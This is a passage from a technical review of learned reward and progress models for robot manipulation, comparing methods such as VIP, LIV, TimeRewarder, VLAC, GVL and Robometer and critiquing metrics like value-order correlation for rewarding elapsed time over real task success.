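Ma and colleagues derive VIP's loss from the problem of finding the best policy for reaching a goal, so VIP may learn more than the demonstrators' timing. If training recovered the optimal value, a demonstrator's hesitation would not distort the values, because each frame's value would reflect the shortest route from there to the goal, whatever the person in the video did next.

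However, the data contains a shorter route than the filmed one only if two videos pass through the same state and one continues more quickly. Household clips come from different rooms with different objects, and each frame has exactly one successor. The goal is a later frame of the same clip, so the data shows only one way to reach it. When clips share no states, the shortest known route is the filmed one, including any pauses.

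A network treats similar pictures alike, so it can connect videos that have no frame in common. Suppose two clips contain nearly the same picture of a gripped cup. In one, the next frame is at distance 3 from the goal, and in the other it is at distance 9. The loss above gives the slow continuation e^(0.98 × 6), or about 360, times the weight of the quick one, so the estimate for the gripped cup is weighted towards the slow demonstrator. In the original derivation, a separate minimisation over V favours the quick continuation, but the practical loss replaces V with the embedding distance and drops that step.

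Training also adds a few pairs of consecutive frames from other videos, which moves unrelated scenes away from the goal. Those scenes show different activities, not failed attempts at the same task.

Ma and colleagues prove that the distance to the goal shrinks at every step of an optimal policy. They expect this to carry over to VIP because they assume that people in videos take near-optimal routes to their goals. Time labels depend on the same assumption, so the proof can't show that VIP works without it.

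One experiment compares VIP with a method that explicitly estimates the value of the demonstrators' own behaviour, by minimising the squared error of the same one-step equation on the same videos. This method beat every earlier encoder in the easier half of a simulated kitchen test, but did much worse than VIP in the harder half, where the robot starts further from the object. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the term that links the first frame to the last, which gives VIP a usable slope over long distances. VIP's objective is therefore better in practice, but the experiment is not evidence that it finds routes that are missing from the videos.

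### How VIP did, and what its smooth curves prove

In the kitchen test, a planner tried out sequences of actions in the simulator and chose among them by VIP's score. The test covered 12 tasks and three camera angles. The planner solved about 30% of the cases with VIP, and made real progress from the harder starting positions only with VIP. When it could try more sequences at each step, its success rate rose to 44% with VIP but often fell with the other encoders.

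A stronger planner finds actions with higher scores, so the decline in success shows that higher scores did not mean better performance on the task. R3M, one of the encoders tested this way, had learned from the same videos.

On a real arm, Ma and colleagues used the score only to decide which recorded actions a policy should imitate most. With about 20 to 30 recordings per task, this raised the success rate from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon on a plate and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. With R3M's score, the success rate stayed at zero on both tasks. Each figure comes from ten trials. The setting is also forgiving, because most recordings showed success and the policy had little chance to learn to reach images that the score overrates.

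To explain these results, Ma and colleagues point to smoothness. They counted the "bumps" in each encoder's curve, meaning the steps at which the distance to the last frame goes up instead of down. In their robot recordings, the shares were:

| Encoder | Steps that moved away from the goal |
|---|---|
| VIP | 24.3% |
| R3M | 32.3% |
| ResNet50, trained to classify photographs | 36.6% |
| MoCo, trained on photographs without labels | 38.0% |
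| CLIP | 43.8% |

A smooth curve helps a planner that improves its actions in small steps, because it can get stuck at any bump. But a score that only predicted elapsed time would also have no bumps, so a low bump count on successful videos could come from a score that tracks the task, the arm or elapsed time. The count can also penalise a correct score, since real demonstrators slip and take detours. Ma and colleagues note that some bumps are natural on Ego4D because a 50-frame clip may not show one task from beginning to end.

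Better evidence comes from their comparison of VIP's reward with a hand-written one on executions that VIP's own planner produced, including failures. On 8 of the 12 tasks, the two rewards agreed closely from at least one camera angle, with an R² of up to 0.95. Part of this agreement could come from the arm, because the hand-written reward also contains terms for the robot's pose and for approaching the object. But in a separate measurement, planning with VIP brought both the robot and the objects closer to their positions in the goal image, which reduces this concern. VIP clearly measures more than time, but the tests don't show how often it would give a higher reward to an empty hand in the right place than to a hand holding the object in the wrong place.

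### LIV and its planning study

VIP needs a photograph of the finished task. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends it to written goals. They started from CLIP and trained on the 90,000 captioned clips of EPIC-KITCHENS-100. LIV's loss adds a CLIP-style term to VIP's, which moves each caption closer to the last frame of its own video and away from the last frames of others. Ma and colleagues prove that if a video consists of one repeated frame, VIP's loss with a written goal becomes CLIP's loss.

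Some of LIV's curves suggest that it follows the state of objects. In one robot video, the distance to the goal rose briefly when the robot lifted a hat unnecessarily high before putting it on a bottle. In recordings of a robot opening something and then closing it, the curve for the written goal "open" ran opposite to the curve for the final image. A score tied to time alone would not do this. But these are chosen examples, and the LIV paper also shows videos on which the written goal gave no sensible curve.

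The planning study is a harder test, because the robot has to act on the score. A planner proposed sequences of actions, predicted the final image of each and chose by how well that image matched a written instruction. The study used two simulators:

- **FrankaKitchen** has five tasks, such as opening a microwave. The planner tried 128 sequences in the true simulator. Because the tasks are hard to find by chance, a fixed opening movement first brought the hand near the right object. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on data from the simulator, used 50 demonstrations per task.
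- **MetaWorld** has six tasks with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. The planner tried 200 sequences in a learned model that predicts video. Fine-tuning used 50,000 short episodes of random movement, with captions computed from what had actually changed in the scene.

Besides LIV, CLIP and R3M, the study included LOREL, a classifier that predicts whether the change from the first image to the current one fulfils the instruction. The table gives success rates in percent. The column for random instructions shows results for the kitchen test with a randomly chosen instruction, and the last column shows results for the MetaWorld planner with three rounds of improvement instead of one.

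| Reward | Kitchen | Kitchen, random instruction | MetaWorld | MetaWorld, stronger planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV, pretrained only | 1.3 ± 0.8 | 1.0 | 29.7 ± 4.7 | 34.0 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 20.0 ± 4.5 | 0.0 | 55.2 ± 5.5 | 57.8 |
| CLIP, pretrained only | 0.0 | – | 18.2 ± 4.4 | 14.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2 ± 4.6 | – | 45.3 ± 2.5 | 44.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2 ± 0.9 | – | 30.7 ± 3.3 | 34.4 |
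| LOREL | 9.6 ± 3.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 ± 3.2 | 55.4 |
| LOREL, starting from R3M | 16.8 ± 3.8 | 0.0 | 47.5 ± 12.7 | 50.6 |
| R3M, pretrained only | 8.8 ± 2.7 | 12.1 | 18.3 ± 7.7 | 18.1 |
| R3M, fine-tuned | 16.1 ± 4.2 | 0.0 | 43.9 ± 3.2 | 50.8 |

The two fine-tuned versions of CLIP show that frame order is a useful training signal. Both start from the same network and learn from the same recordings, but only LIV's loss uses the frames before the last. LIV's loss raised success from 3.2% to 15.2% in the kitchen and from 30.7% to 45.3% in MetaWorld.

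Human video alone did not produce a usable reward in the kitchen, where the pretrained LIV solved 1.3% of the trials. The pretrained R3M solved 8.8% with the correct instruction and 12.1% with a random one. Ma and colleagues conclude that R3M's score did not depend on the instruction and favoured any action that visibly changed the scene. They trace this to R3M's training, which rewarded higher scores for frames further apart in time. Such frames usually differ more in appearance, so R3M learned to measure visual change.

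A robot with this reward would get credit for knocking a cup off the table. Disturbing the nearest object could still succeed in the kitchen because the opening movement had already placed the hand beside the right object, so the first thing it disturbed was probably the one in the instruction. In MetaWorld, where even random movements shift the objects, R3M's advantage disappeared.

R3M's error doesn't involve counting frames, because the score compares two images and has no other information about how much time lies between them.

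Fine-tuning made the score depend on the instruction. The fine-tuned R3M reached a 16.1% success rate with the right instruction and zero with a random one, and every other fine-tuned model in that test also fell to zero with a random instruction. The kitchen demonstrations were all successful, so contrast between tasks was apparently enough to produce this dependence. The test doesn't show whether the score also separates a completed task from a near miss, and with success rates of 20% or less, many of the failures could have been near misses.

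CLIP and R3M both scored lower with the stronger planner. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the planner exploited errors in those rewards, but the evidence is weaker than the LIV paper suggests. CLIP fell from 18.2% to 14.7%, a drop smaller than the spread of its first result, and R3M hardly changed, going from 18.3% to 18.1%. The pretrained LIV rose from 29.7% to 34%. The safer conclusion is that extra planning brought CLIP and R3M no benefit, whereas nearly all the fine-tuned rewards improved. The decline in the VIP paper is better evidence of exploitation because it covered several planner strengths.

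### LIV on a thousand robot videos

A year later, Ma and colleagues tested LIV without fine-tuning in the paper that introduced GVL, which prompts a VLM to score shuffled frames. They took 20 recordings from each of 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment and measured the value-order correlation, which is how well each model's scores matched the order of the frames.

With written goals, LIV's scores were no better than random, while GVL's correlations were mostly well above zero. This comparison covers a much broader sample than the curves in the LIV paper, and it is consistent with the 1.3% result in the kitchen. LIV was trained on kitchen videos filmed from a person's head, and the link it learned between words and pictures did not generalize to robots.

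With image goals, LIV was only slightly behind GVL. These results come from different datasets, the ones without captions, so the gap between word and image goals could partly reflect the data. LIV's good showing also has a simpler explanation, since Ma and colleagues point out that an embedding that captures only image similarity can already produce rising scores.

If the camera is fixed and the arm moves the cup steadily to the shelf, frame 9 looks most like frame 10, frame 8 a little less, and frame 1 the least. Similarity to frame 10 therefore rises throughout the video, even if the network can't recognize a cup or a shelf.

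The goal image in this test was the last frame of the same recording. If the robot had dropped the cup at frame 7 and carried on, the last frame would show an empty hand over the shelf, and the earlier frames would still grow steadily more similar to it. A failed execution would get almost the same rising curve as a successful one. Using the last frame of a successful video as the goal instead would help only a little, because the two final images differ in one small object, the cup. An embedding has to give the cup more weight than the whole arm to penalise the drop, and training on successful videos does little to encourage this.

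## Models that predict percentage complete or time between frames

VIP and R3M use time only to shape an embedding. Other methods train a network to predict time directly, as a number of frames, a percentage of the video, or the seconds remaining, using the recording's timestamps as targets.

### Counting the frames to a goal image

Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, trained the plainest model of this kind, HOLD, on 220,847 clips of people handling objects, each about four seconds long. The network receives the three most recent images and a goal image g. It estimates d(s, g), the number of frames from the current image s to the goal. Any later frame of a clip can serve as the goal in training, and the loss is the squared error

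L = Σ (d(s_t, s_{t+δ}) − δ)²

summed over all clips, starting frames t and gaps δ. Unlike VIP's distance, this one need not be symmetric.

The reward for a step is

r = −max(0, d(s_{t+1}, g) − d(g, g)) / T

where T is a constant that sets the scale. The term d(g, g) ought to be zero, but some clips run on after the person has finished, so the network can predict remaining frames even when the scene already matches the goal.

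VIP rewards each reduction in distance, whereas HOLD penalizes the whole remaining distance at every step. Alakuijala and colleagues also tried rewarding reductions, but their policies learned less well, and they suspect noise in the predictions. On held-out clips the predictions were off by about 18 frames on average, while a single step changes the true distance by one. But HOLD's penalty on the whole distance isn't potential-based shaping, so the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the original task remains the best. A robot that stops wherever the predicted distance is small keeps receiving a small penalty for the rest of the execution.

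A second version of HOLD replaces the regression with an embedding trained with the single-camera loss from *Time-Contrastive Networks*. Adding it to a success-only reward sped up learning. With the success reward alone, a simulated arm needed ten times as much practice to push a puck equally well, and more than 18 times as much to open a drawer.

When Alakuijala and colleagues removed the success reward from the pushing task, the policy quickly learned to match the arm's position in the goal image and ignored the puck. They explain that the parts of a scene the robot moves directly predict elapsed time very well, so a learned distance tends to depend mostly on them. In the drawer task, too, the policy got stuck matching the arm's position until they split the task in two with an intermediate goal image. The learned reward alone was enough for closing a drawer, probably because the hand can't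 reach its final position without pushing the drawer shut.

Here an actual policy learned the equivalent of moving an empty hand to the shelf. The model saw at most three recent frames, so it could not have counted frames from the start of the execution. Ordering frames more accurately also didn't produce a better reward. The regression model ordered frames from human clips slightly better than the embedding version did (a rank correlation of 0.67 against 0.62), yet the embedding version gave a better reward for learning to push.

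### TimeRewarder: the signed gap between two frames

Liu, Wen and colleagues do without a goal image. TimeRewarder's input is two frames, u and v, from one video of T frames, in either order. Its target is the gap between them as a signed fraction of the video:

d_uv = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a ten-frame cup video, the target is 3/9, or about 0.33, for going from frame 3 to frame 6, and −0.33 for going from frame 6 to frame 3. A network that always predicts a positive value therefore gets the sign wrong for half the pairs. To get it right, a network has to tell from the images which frame came first, although the arm's position may be enough for that.

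The loss treats the prediction as a classification. Liu, Wen and colleagues divide the range from −1 to 1 into 20 bins and split each target between the two nearest ones. If y_k is the target's weight on bin k and p_k is the network's probability for it, the loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ y_k log p_k

Replacing this with plain regression caused large drops on tasks where a long approach leads up to one short decisive action, such as lifting a ball. Training also favours short gaps, with a probability proportional to one over the gap, because the reward uses only neighbouring frames:

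r_t = F(o_t, o_{t+1}) + α · success

F is the predicted gap between the current image and the next, and success is the environment's true signal, either 1 or 0. The weight α is ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 or so attempts.

Over a perfect demonstration, the learned rewards add up to 1. If the predictions were fully consistent, a robot that moved in a circle would receive a total reward of 0, but the network doesn't guarantee that F(a, b) + F(b, c) equals F(a, c). An error of +0.01 on a motionless scene, repeated for 100 steps, would add up to the same reward as finishing the task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Yuheng* that sums of frame-to-frame predictions can drift in this way when a robot stalls or goes backwards.

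Liu, Wen and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten simulated MetaWorld tasks, with 100 videos per task and 200,000 steps of practice, and repeated each run eight times. On nine tasks it learned faster than the other methods, including VIP, and reached the highest final success rate, which was nearly perfect in most cases. It also beat the simulator's hand-written reward on nine tasks. The researchers think the hand-written reward gives too little guidance before the robot's hand touches the object.

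All these policies also received the true success signal. The paper reports no successes within 200,000 steps of training without it, but this may refer only to a competing method. The main results therefore show that TimeRewarder guides a robot well towards a success signal, but not whether it could replace one.

Human video helped when robot video was scarce. On three tasks, success rates were low with either one robot demonstration or 20 human videos alone, and substantially higher with both.

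Liu, Wen and colleagues plot one successful and one failed execution for each of two tasks as evidence that TimeRewarder's score detects unproductive behaviour. In the basketball task, the failed robot grasps the ball but never lifts it. TimeRewarder gives this attempt partial credit, and its curve then separates from that of the successful attempt. In the window task, the failed robot makes the opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP wrongly scored this motion as progress because it resembled the real one, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when the hand made meaningful contact.

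The window example is more informative because a score based on the usual motion should have risen there. The training videos may have helped, since Liu, Wen and colleagues deliberately varied the starting positions of the robot and the objects, which made the arm's position alone a poorer guide to elapsed time than in a fixed scene. But the example is one execution of one task, chosen by the people who built the model.

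An experiment with eight runs per task gives broader support: training only on forward pairs sharply reduced success in basketball and in pushing a kettle with a stick. Failed grasps are common in both tasks, and the forward-only model scored them as partial success. Reversed pairs evidently help the model recognize failure, but Gu and colleagues object that a successful video played backwards doesn't show how robots really fail, so models trained this way still overestimate progress.

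### VLAC: a share of the time remaining

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a VLM, called VLAC, on more than 4,000 hours of human and robot video. Its input is two images and the task in words, with a reference demonstration as an option. For a move from frame i to frame i + Δt, the target is

c = Δt / (T − i)

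which is the share of the remaining video that the move covers. In the ten-frame cup video, going from frame 2 to frame 4 covers two of the eight remaining frames and has the target 0.25. Going from frame 6 to frame 8 covers two of four and has 0.5. Single steps are worth 1/9 at the start and 1 at the end. Taken literally, the formula gives −1 for going back from frame 8 to frame 6, so undoing a late step costs more than the step earned.

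VLAC writes its predicted number as text, so it is presumably trained the way language models usually are, by raising the probability of the correct next token. The robot's reward is the number VLAC outputs when it compares the images from before and after an action.

Zhai and colleagues explicitly assume that the videos show efficient successes, in which progress rises with time. They correct the labels where this assumption clearly fails. If two frames differ by less than 1% in their pixels, they set the target to 0, so that a pause doesn't count as progress. They also pair 5% of the samples with an instruction from a different video and set those targets to 0.

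The correction for pauses applies only when the whole picture stands still, so it would usually not apply to an empty hand that carries on towards the shelf, which changes the picture by more than 1%. VLAC's judgement of whether a task is finished is also based on elapsed time, since frames from the first 80% of a video count as unfinished and frames from the last 5% as finished.

VLAC worked as a reward on real robots. On four tasks, policies first trained on about 100 demonstrations improved from roughly 30% success to roughly 90% within 200 attempts. VLAC also determined when a task was done, so the policies had no separate success signal to correct its mistakes. The final success rates come from ten trials per task.

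Zhai and colleagues also tested VLAC on successful and failed executions from RoboFAC, a dataset it had not trained on. They gave VLAC one example and measured how closely its scores followed the order of the frames, with the video played both forwards and in reverse. The combined correlation was 0.89 for successes and 0.44 for failures. A failed attempt often makes real progress before it goes wrong, so the correlation for failures need not be zero even if the scores are correct.

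### RynnValue: seconds to completion

RynnValue receives eight frames and an instruction. If t_i is the time of frame i and t_G the time of completion, its main target is the number of seconds left:

v_i = max(0, t_G − t_i)

A second output predicts the signed time from each frame to the next one shown. Huang and colleagues train both outputs with cross-entropy over 256 bins. The bins are narrower near zero because half the training frames lie within 12 seconds of completion. A third loss term trains the model to describe the video and to judge whether it matches the instruction and ends in success.

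For the reward, they use the negative of the predicted time as the potential, Φ = −v, and add its discounted change to a success-only reward:

r_t = 0.1 · (γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t) + (0 if the step completes the task, otherwise −1)

This is potential-based shaping, so even a bad prediction does not change which policy is best. On four real tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate was 72.5% after practice with RynnValue's score, 52.5% with Robometer's score and 48.8% with the success-only reward. People supplied the success labels in all three cases.

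For a smooth ten-frame cup video recorded at one frame per second, the four models compare as follows.

| Model | Input | Target | Frames 6 and 8 of the cup video | Loss | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD (regression) | Recent images and a goal image | Frames to the goal image | 4 and 2 frames from the last image | Squared error | Minus the remaining distance |
| TimeRewarder | Two images | Gap as a share of the video | +0.22 | Cross-entropy, 20 bins | Predicted gap between successive images |
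| VLAC | Two images and an instruction | Gap as a share of the time left | +0.5 | Text prediction | Predicted gap between successive images |
| RynnValue | Eight images and an instruction | Seconds to completion | 4 and 2 seconds left | Cross-entropy, 256 bins, plus text prediction | Discounted change in minus the seconds left |

Huang and colleagues emphasise predicting seconds instead of a share of the video. In their results, this choice seems to matter little, and far less than how the frames are presented. The model's agreement with human rankings of executions fell from 0.704 to 0.667 with normalised targets, but to 0.159 without shuffling the frames.

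### Asking a VLM for the percentage

GVL is a five-step procedure that involves no training on robot data. Ma and colleagues give an existing VLM (Gemini 1.5 Pro in most of their tests) a written prompt and the frames of one video.

1. Pick 30 frames from the video, whatever its length.
2. Show the first frame and state that the task is 0% complete in it.
3. Show the other frames in random order, in the same prompt, and tell the model that the order is random.
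4. Ask for a short description of each frame and then a completion percentage, so that the model has its earlier answers in view when it gives the next one.
5. Put the percentages back into the original order of the frames.

Without the first frame as an anchor, the model could not always tell which way the video ran, since opening a drawer and closing it produce the same pictures. A user can also start the prompt with worked examples, which are shuffled frames from another video labeled with their correct percentages. These percentages are calculated from elapsed time, so the examples teach the model to reproduce t/T. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, one example raised the median correlation between the percentages and the frame order from 0.12 to 0.37. Examples from a different task, or of a person doing the same task, also helped.

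GVL needs to compare frames within one prompt. On a sample of robot videos from the RT-1 dataset, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the frame order. When Ma and colleagues asked about one frame at a time, the average was −0.08, no better than chance.

In their central experiment, Ma and colleagues tested what shuffling adds. They recorded 1,000 executions of each of six simulated two-armed tasks, using policies that succeeded about half the time. For every execution, they computed the correlation between the model's percentages and the chronological order of the frames. With the frames in their original order, the percentages rose steadily whether or not the execution succeeded, so the correlations had much the same distribution for successes and failures. With shuffled frames, successes tended to have high correlations, while those of failures were spread about evenly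 over the whole range.

GVL's correlation scores help distinguish successful executions from failed ones, but with many errors.
Classifying an execution as a success when its correlation exceeded 0.5 was correct in 71% of cases, or 75% with one worked example. Asking the same VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded was correct in 62% of cases, and guessing would have been correct in about half. With the example, 85% of the executions that GVL accepted were successes, but it missed 30% of the successes.

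In another test, Ma and colleagues paired videos of 13 tasks with the instructions for all 13. When the frames were in order, the correlation was high whichever instruction was used. When the frames were shuffled, it was highest for the right instruction on nine of the 13 tasks, and the model often gave no score for a mismatched pair. The percentages predicted for ordered frames depended on neither the quality of the execution nor the task in the instruction.

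The percentages were accurate enough to help some policies. Ma and colleagues used them to give more weight to demonstrated actions that raised the percentage, and compared the resulting policies with plain imitation on seven real tasks. Success improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. Those two also had the lowest correlations, because the overhead camera didn't show enough detail.

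### What shuffling removes and what it leaves

Shuffling a video's frames hides each frame's place in the sequence, so a model can't simply count frames to judge progress. GVL shuffles the frames whenever it scores a video. RynnValue is trained on shuffled frames but receives them in order when it scores a robot. Training on shuffled frames gives it little opportunity to learn that a later position means a later stage.

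The two methods also treat the model's earlier answers differently. Ma and colleagues want the model to have access to them because they keep the percentages consistent with one another. Huang and colleagues block them during training so that the model can't simply extrapolate from them, but lift the restriction in use, which raised the agreement with human rankings from 0.646 to 0.704. Each ranking depends only on the prediction for an execution's last frame, so, as they point out, the gain doesn't show that the model is better at detecting a slip in the middle.

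Shuffling and blocking do not change what the frames show, so a model can still sort them by the position of the hand. In the ten-frame execution with the dropped cup, such a model's predictions would have a correlation of 1 with the frame order, and GVL's threshold would accept the execution as a success. The true progress values have a rank correlation of about 0.01 with the frame order, so GVL would reject the execution if the model followed the cup instead.

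GVL's detector therefore works best on failures that look disorderly. Ma and colleagues attribute its low correlations on poor executions to irregular or repetitive behaviour, which makes the original order of the frames hard to recover. A smooth failure lacks these signs, as in the earlier example where the nuts landed beside the plate while GVL's score kept rising.

Results from Yuheng also suggest that removing the frame count isn't enough. It compares one image at a time with labelled images from a single demonstration, so it has no sequence of frames to count. Yet Liu, Wang and colleagues report that training the same network on labels for what the robot had achieved, instead of time labels, halved the error per frame. They also changed how they sampled the training frames, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

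Shuffling a video's frames discards useful information when the task is repetitive. In a shuffled video of stirring, for example, no model can distinguish the third turn from the eighth. Ma and colleagues name wiping and stirring as difficult cases for their measure because the frames have no unique order.

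## What tests on successful, failed and reversed videos show

Researchers usually test a reward model on recorded videos before using it to train a policy, because this costs less than running a robot. The most common test uses only successful videos, and a model that only counts frames gets a perfect score on it. Tests on failed and reversed videos show more about what a model has learned.

### Value-order correlation

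Ma and colleagues introduced the value-order correlation (VOC) together with GVL. Until then, researchers had mostly judged such models by eye, checking on a few videos whether the curve rose smoothly. VOC turns this check into a number that anyone can compute for hundreds of datasets. For a video of T frames with scores v₁ to v_T, it is

VOC = corr((rank v₁, …, rank v_T), (1, …, T))

where the rank of a score is its place in the list from lowest to highest. VOC is 1 if the scores put the frames in the order in which they occurred, about 0 if the two orders have nothing to do with each other, and −1 if the scores reverse the order.

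A pure time predictor gives frame t the score t/T, so its VOC is exactly 1 for every video, whether the robot puts the cup on the shelf, drops it or moves its arm aimlessly.

Researchers compute the correlation in different ways. Ma and colleagues use ranks, and so do Liu, Du and colleagues in their RoboValue benchmark, because ranks don't depend on how fast the score rises. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who built Robometer, use the Pearson correlation, which is 1 only if the scores lie on a straight line. A model that predicts only elapsed time gets 1 with either method. On a ten-frame video, a score of (t/10)² has a rank correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.97. The difference is usually small, but the Pearson correlation favours models whose scores rise at a constant rate over models whose scores rise more slowly during a slow step.

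VOC also penalises a model that correctly lowers its progress estimate after a setback. Suppose the cup slips after frame 4 of a successful video and the robot picks it up again, so that true progress runs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0. A model that predicts these values exactly has a VOC of 0.83, which is lower than the frame counter's. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* and replace the frame order with a target that falls wherever annotators marked an error. Their target still rises evenly with time within each error-free stage of the task, so it still partly tracks elapsed time. *ViVa* (2026), which presents a value model built on video generation, also warns that a higher correlation over a whole video doesn't necessarily mean better values. It checks whether the value drops at hand-marked error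 frames.

A low VOC is also ambiguous, because it can come from a bad model, aimless robot movements or a badly placed camera. Ma and colleagues use GVL's average VOC to grade both datasets and GVL itself. RoboNet, which contains scripted and random robot movements, got −0.85. DROID got −0.01 even though people operated its robots, and its low-scoring recordings often had camera angles that hid the arm or the object. A model that tracked only elapsed time would have scored 1 on both datasets.

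### Comparing whole executions

Two other measures use failed executions. Both start from the score that a model gives to the last frame of each execution.

Kendall's tau, the ranking measure from the RynnValue experiments, compares executions of the same task in pairs. Among all pairs that differ in quality, let C be the number that the model puts in the right order and D the number that it puts in the wrong order. Then

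τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

A tie adds to neither C nor D but still counts toward the total number of pairs. If a model scores a failed attempt 0.3, a partly successful one 0.6 and a full success 0.5, it orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ is 1/3. When there are no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2.

The success-failure gap is the mean final score of the successful executions minus that of the failed ones. Unlike tau, the gap depends on the scale of the scores. A model that gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.50 has a perfect tau but a gap of only 0.01, which is too small to guide a policy if the scores are at all noisy.

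A pure time predictor ends every execution with a score of T/T = 1. All its pairs are ties, so its tau and gap are both 0. In the ten-frame example with the dropped cup, true progress ends at 0.2, compared with 1 for a smooth success, which gives a tau of 1 and a gap of 0.8. A score that follows the hand ends at 1 in both executions, so its tau and gap are also 0. Low values of tau and the gap therefore don't distinguish a model that tracks time from one that follows the hand.

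If a model instead counts frames without dividing by the length of the video, its final score is higher for longer executions, so tau depends on how long the failed attempts last. Tau is negative if failed attempts run until a time limit. It is positive if people stop hopeless attempts early, even though the score doesn't measure success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues guard against this by giving Robometer the same small number of frames whatever the length of the execution.

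### Robometer and its competitors

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared nine models or model versions on 976 recordings from three universities. The recordings showed six bodies, including human hands, and none was in any model's training data. People had labelled the attempts as failed, suboptimal or successful.

The comparison also included two other models. TOPReward scores a video by the probability that a VLM answers "true" when asked whether the video shows the task being completed. Robo-Dopamine is a VLM fine-tuned to predict how far the task advances or falls back between two moments.

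| Model | VOC (Pearson) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, larger version | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

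VOC and tau roughly agree. The models with a VOC of 0.8 or more are also the ones with a useful tau, so VOC can screen out models that have learned very little. It is much less useful for choosing among the good ones. Robometer's VOC is only 0.06 higher than the larger RoboReward's, but Robometer orders about 82% of pairs correctly, compared with about 74% for RoboReward. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels had a VOC of 0.93, almost as high as the full model's, but a tau of only 0.31.

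VLAC, GVL and TOPReward have low values in both columns, which points to noisy scores or poor scene understanding rather than time-tracking. A model that followed the clock would have a VOC close to 1. By contrast, on the recordings from one robot arm at the University of Southern California, ReWiND had a VOC of 0.77 and a tau of −0.13. It ordered the frames of successful videos fairly well but ranked the executions slightly worse than chance. One would expect this combination from a score that follows time or the usual motion, although the set covers only four tasks and the negative sign may be an accident.

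The comparison puts some models at a disadvantage. Robo-Dopamine normally receives an image of the goal but was tested without one. RoboReward was built to grade finished attempts but here had to score single frames. ReWiND's small network was designed for much less data. These disadvantages make the ranking of the models less certain, but they don't affect the point that a model can have a high VOC and still rank executions poorly.

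A separate test in the same paper included a method that can't rely on elapsed time. RL-VLM-F shows a VLM only the last frames of two executions, with no frame count or curve to extrapolate, and asks which is closer to the goal. With GPT-5 mini, it picked the better execution in 55.5% of pairs that differed in quality, against 82.5% for Robometer, which compares the full videos. The VLM therefore couldn't reliably tell good results from bad ones, even without timing information to mislead it. When the two videos showed different tasks, RL-VLM-F chose the one that matched the instruction 65.1% of the time and Robometer 97.6%, so both were less accurate at judging quality than at recognising the task.

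### High correlation, almost no gap

The measures differ most on RoboFAC, a collection of 9,440 failed and 1,282 successful executions, most of them simulated, across 16 tasks. Zhai and colleagues also tested VLAC on it. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used RoboFAC to fine-tune both Robometer and Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose VLM from which they had built Robometer.

After full fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL had a VOC of 0.727 and a tau of 0.102. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average final score was only 0.008 higher for successes than for failures (the success-failure gap), so a policy trained on this score would get almost no extra reward for succeeding.

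Before fine-tuning, Robometer had a lower VOC, 0.652, but a tau of 0.436 and a gap of 0.141. Someone choosing between these two models by VOC would pick the wrong one. Fine-tuning raised Robometer's VOC to 0.884, its tau to 0.802 and its gap to 0.302.

Qwen3-VL's results resemble those of a pure time predictor with some noise, but this isn't proof that it counted frames. To score a moment, Robometer receives the video up to that moment, reduced to a fixed number of frames. If Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues queried the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL in the same way, the number of frames in the input carried little information about elapsed time. Its predictions could still have depended on the arm's movement or on how much the scene had changed since the first frame.

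Qwen3-VL's training data consisted mostly of failures, but the result also doesn't show that failures in the training data are useless. Its training was short, at about 500 steps for the lighter form of fine-tuning, and its output layers started from random values. Plausibly, a network learns the order of frames before it learns to distinguish success from failure. In that case, VOC would rise early in training and be a poor measure of whether the network had learned that distinction.

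### Where the models disagree with people

Tian and colleagues evaluated reward models by comparing them with human judgement, without using frame order. They used RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at several laboratories test robot policies. An evaluator writes an instruction and has several policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then scores each attempt from 0 to 100.

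Tian and colleagues sorted the tasks into seven types, from picking and placing objects through pushing, opening, stacking, reorienting and pouring to using tools. They tested three reward models: ReWiND, which they trained on Open X-Embodiment, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine. For every pair of executions with different human scores, they checked whether the model preferred the same one. If P_c is the set of such pairs for task c and D_c is the share on which model and human disagree, the overall agreement is

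A = 1 − Σ |P_c| D_c / Σ |P_c|

so each task counts in proportion to its number of pairs, and guessing gives 0.5.

On pick-and-place tasks, the three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement was in the low to mid-60s on reorienting and pouring, and 52% to 62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. The equivalent Kendall's tau fell from between 0.44 and 0.54 on pick-and-place to between 0.04 and 0.24 on tool use.

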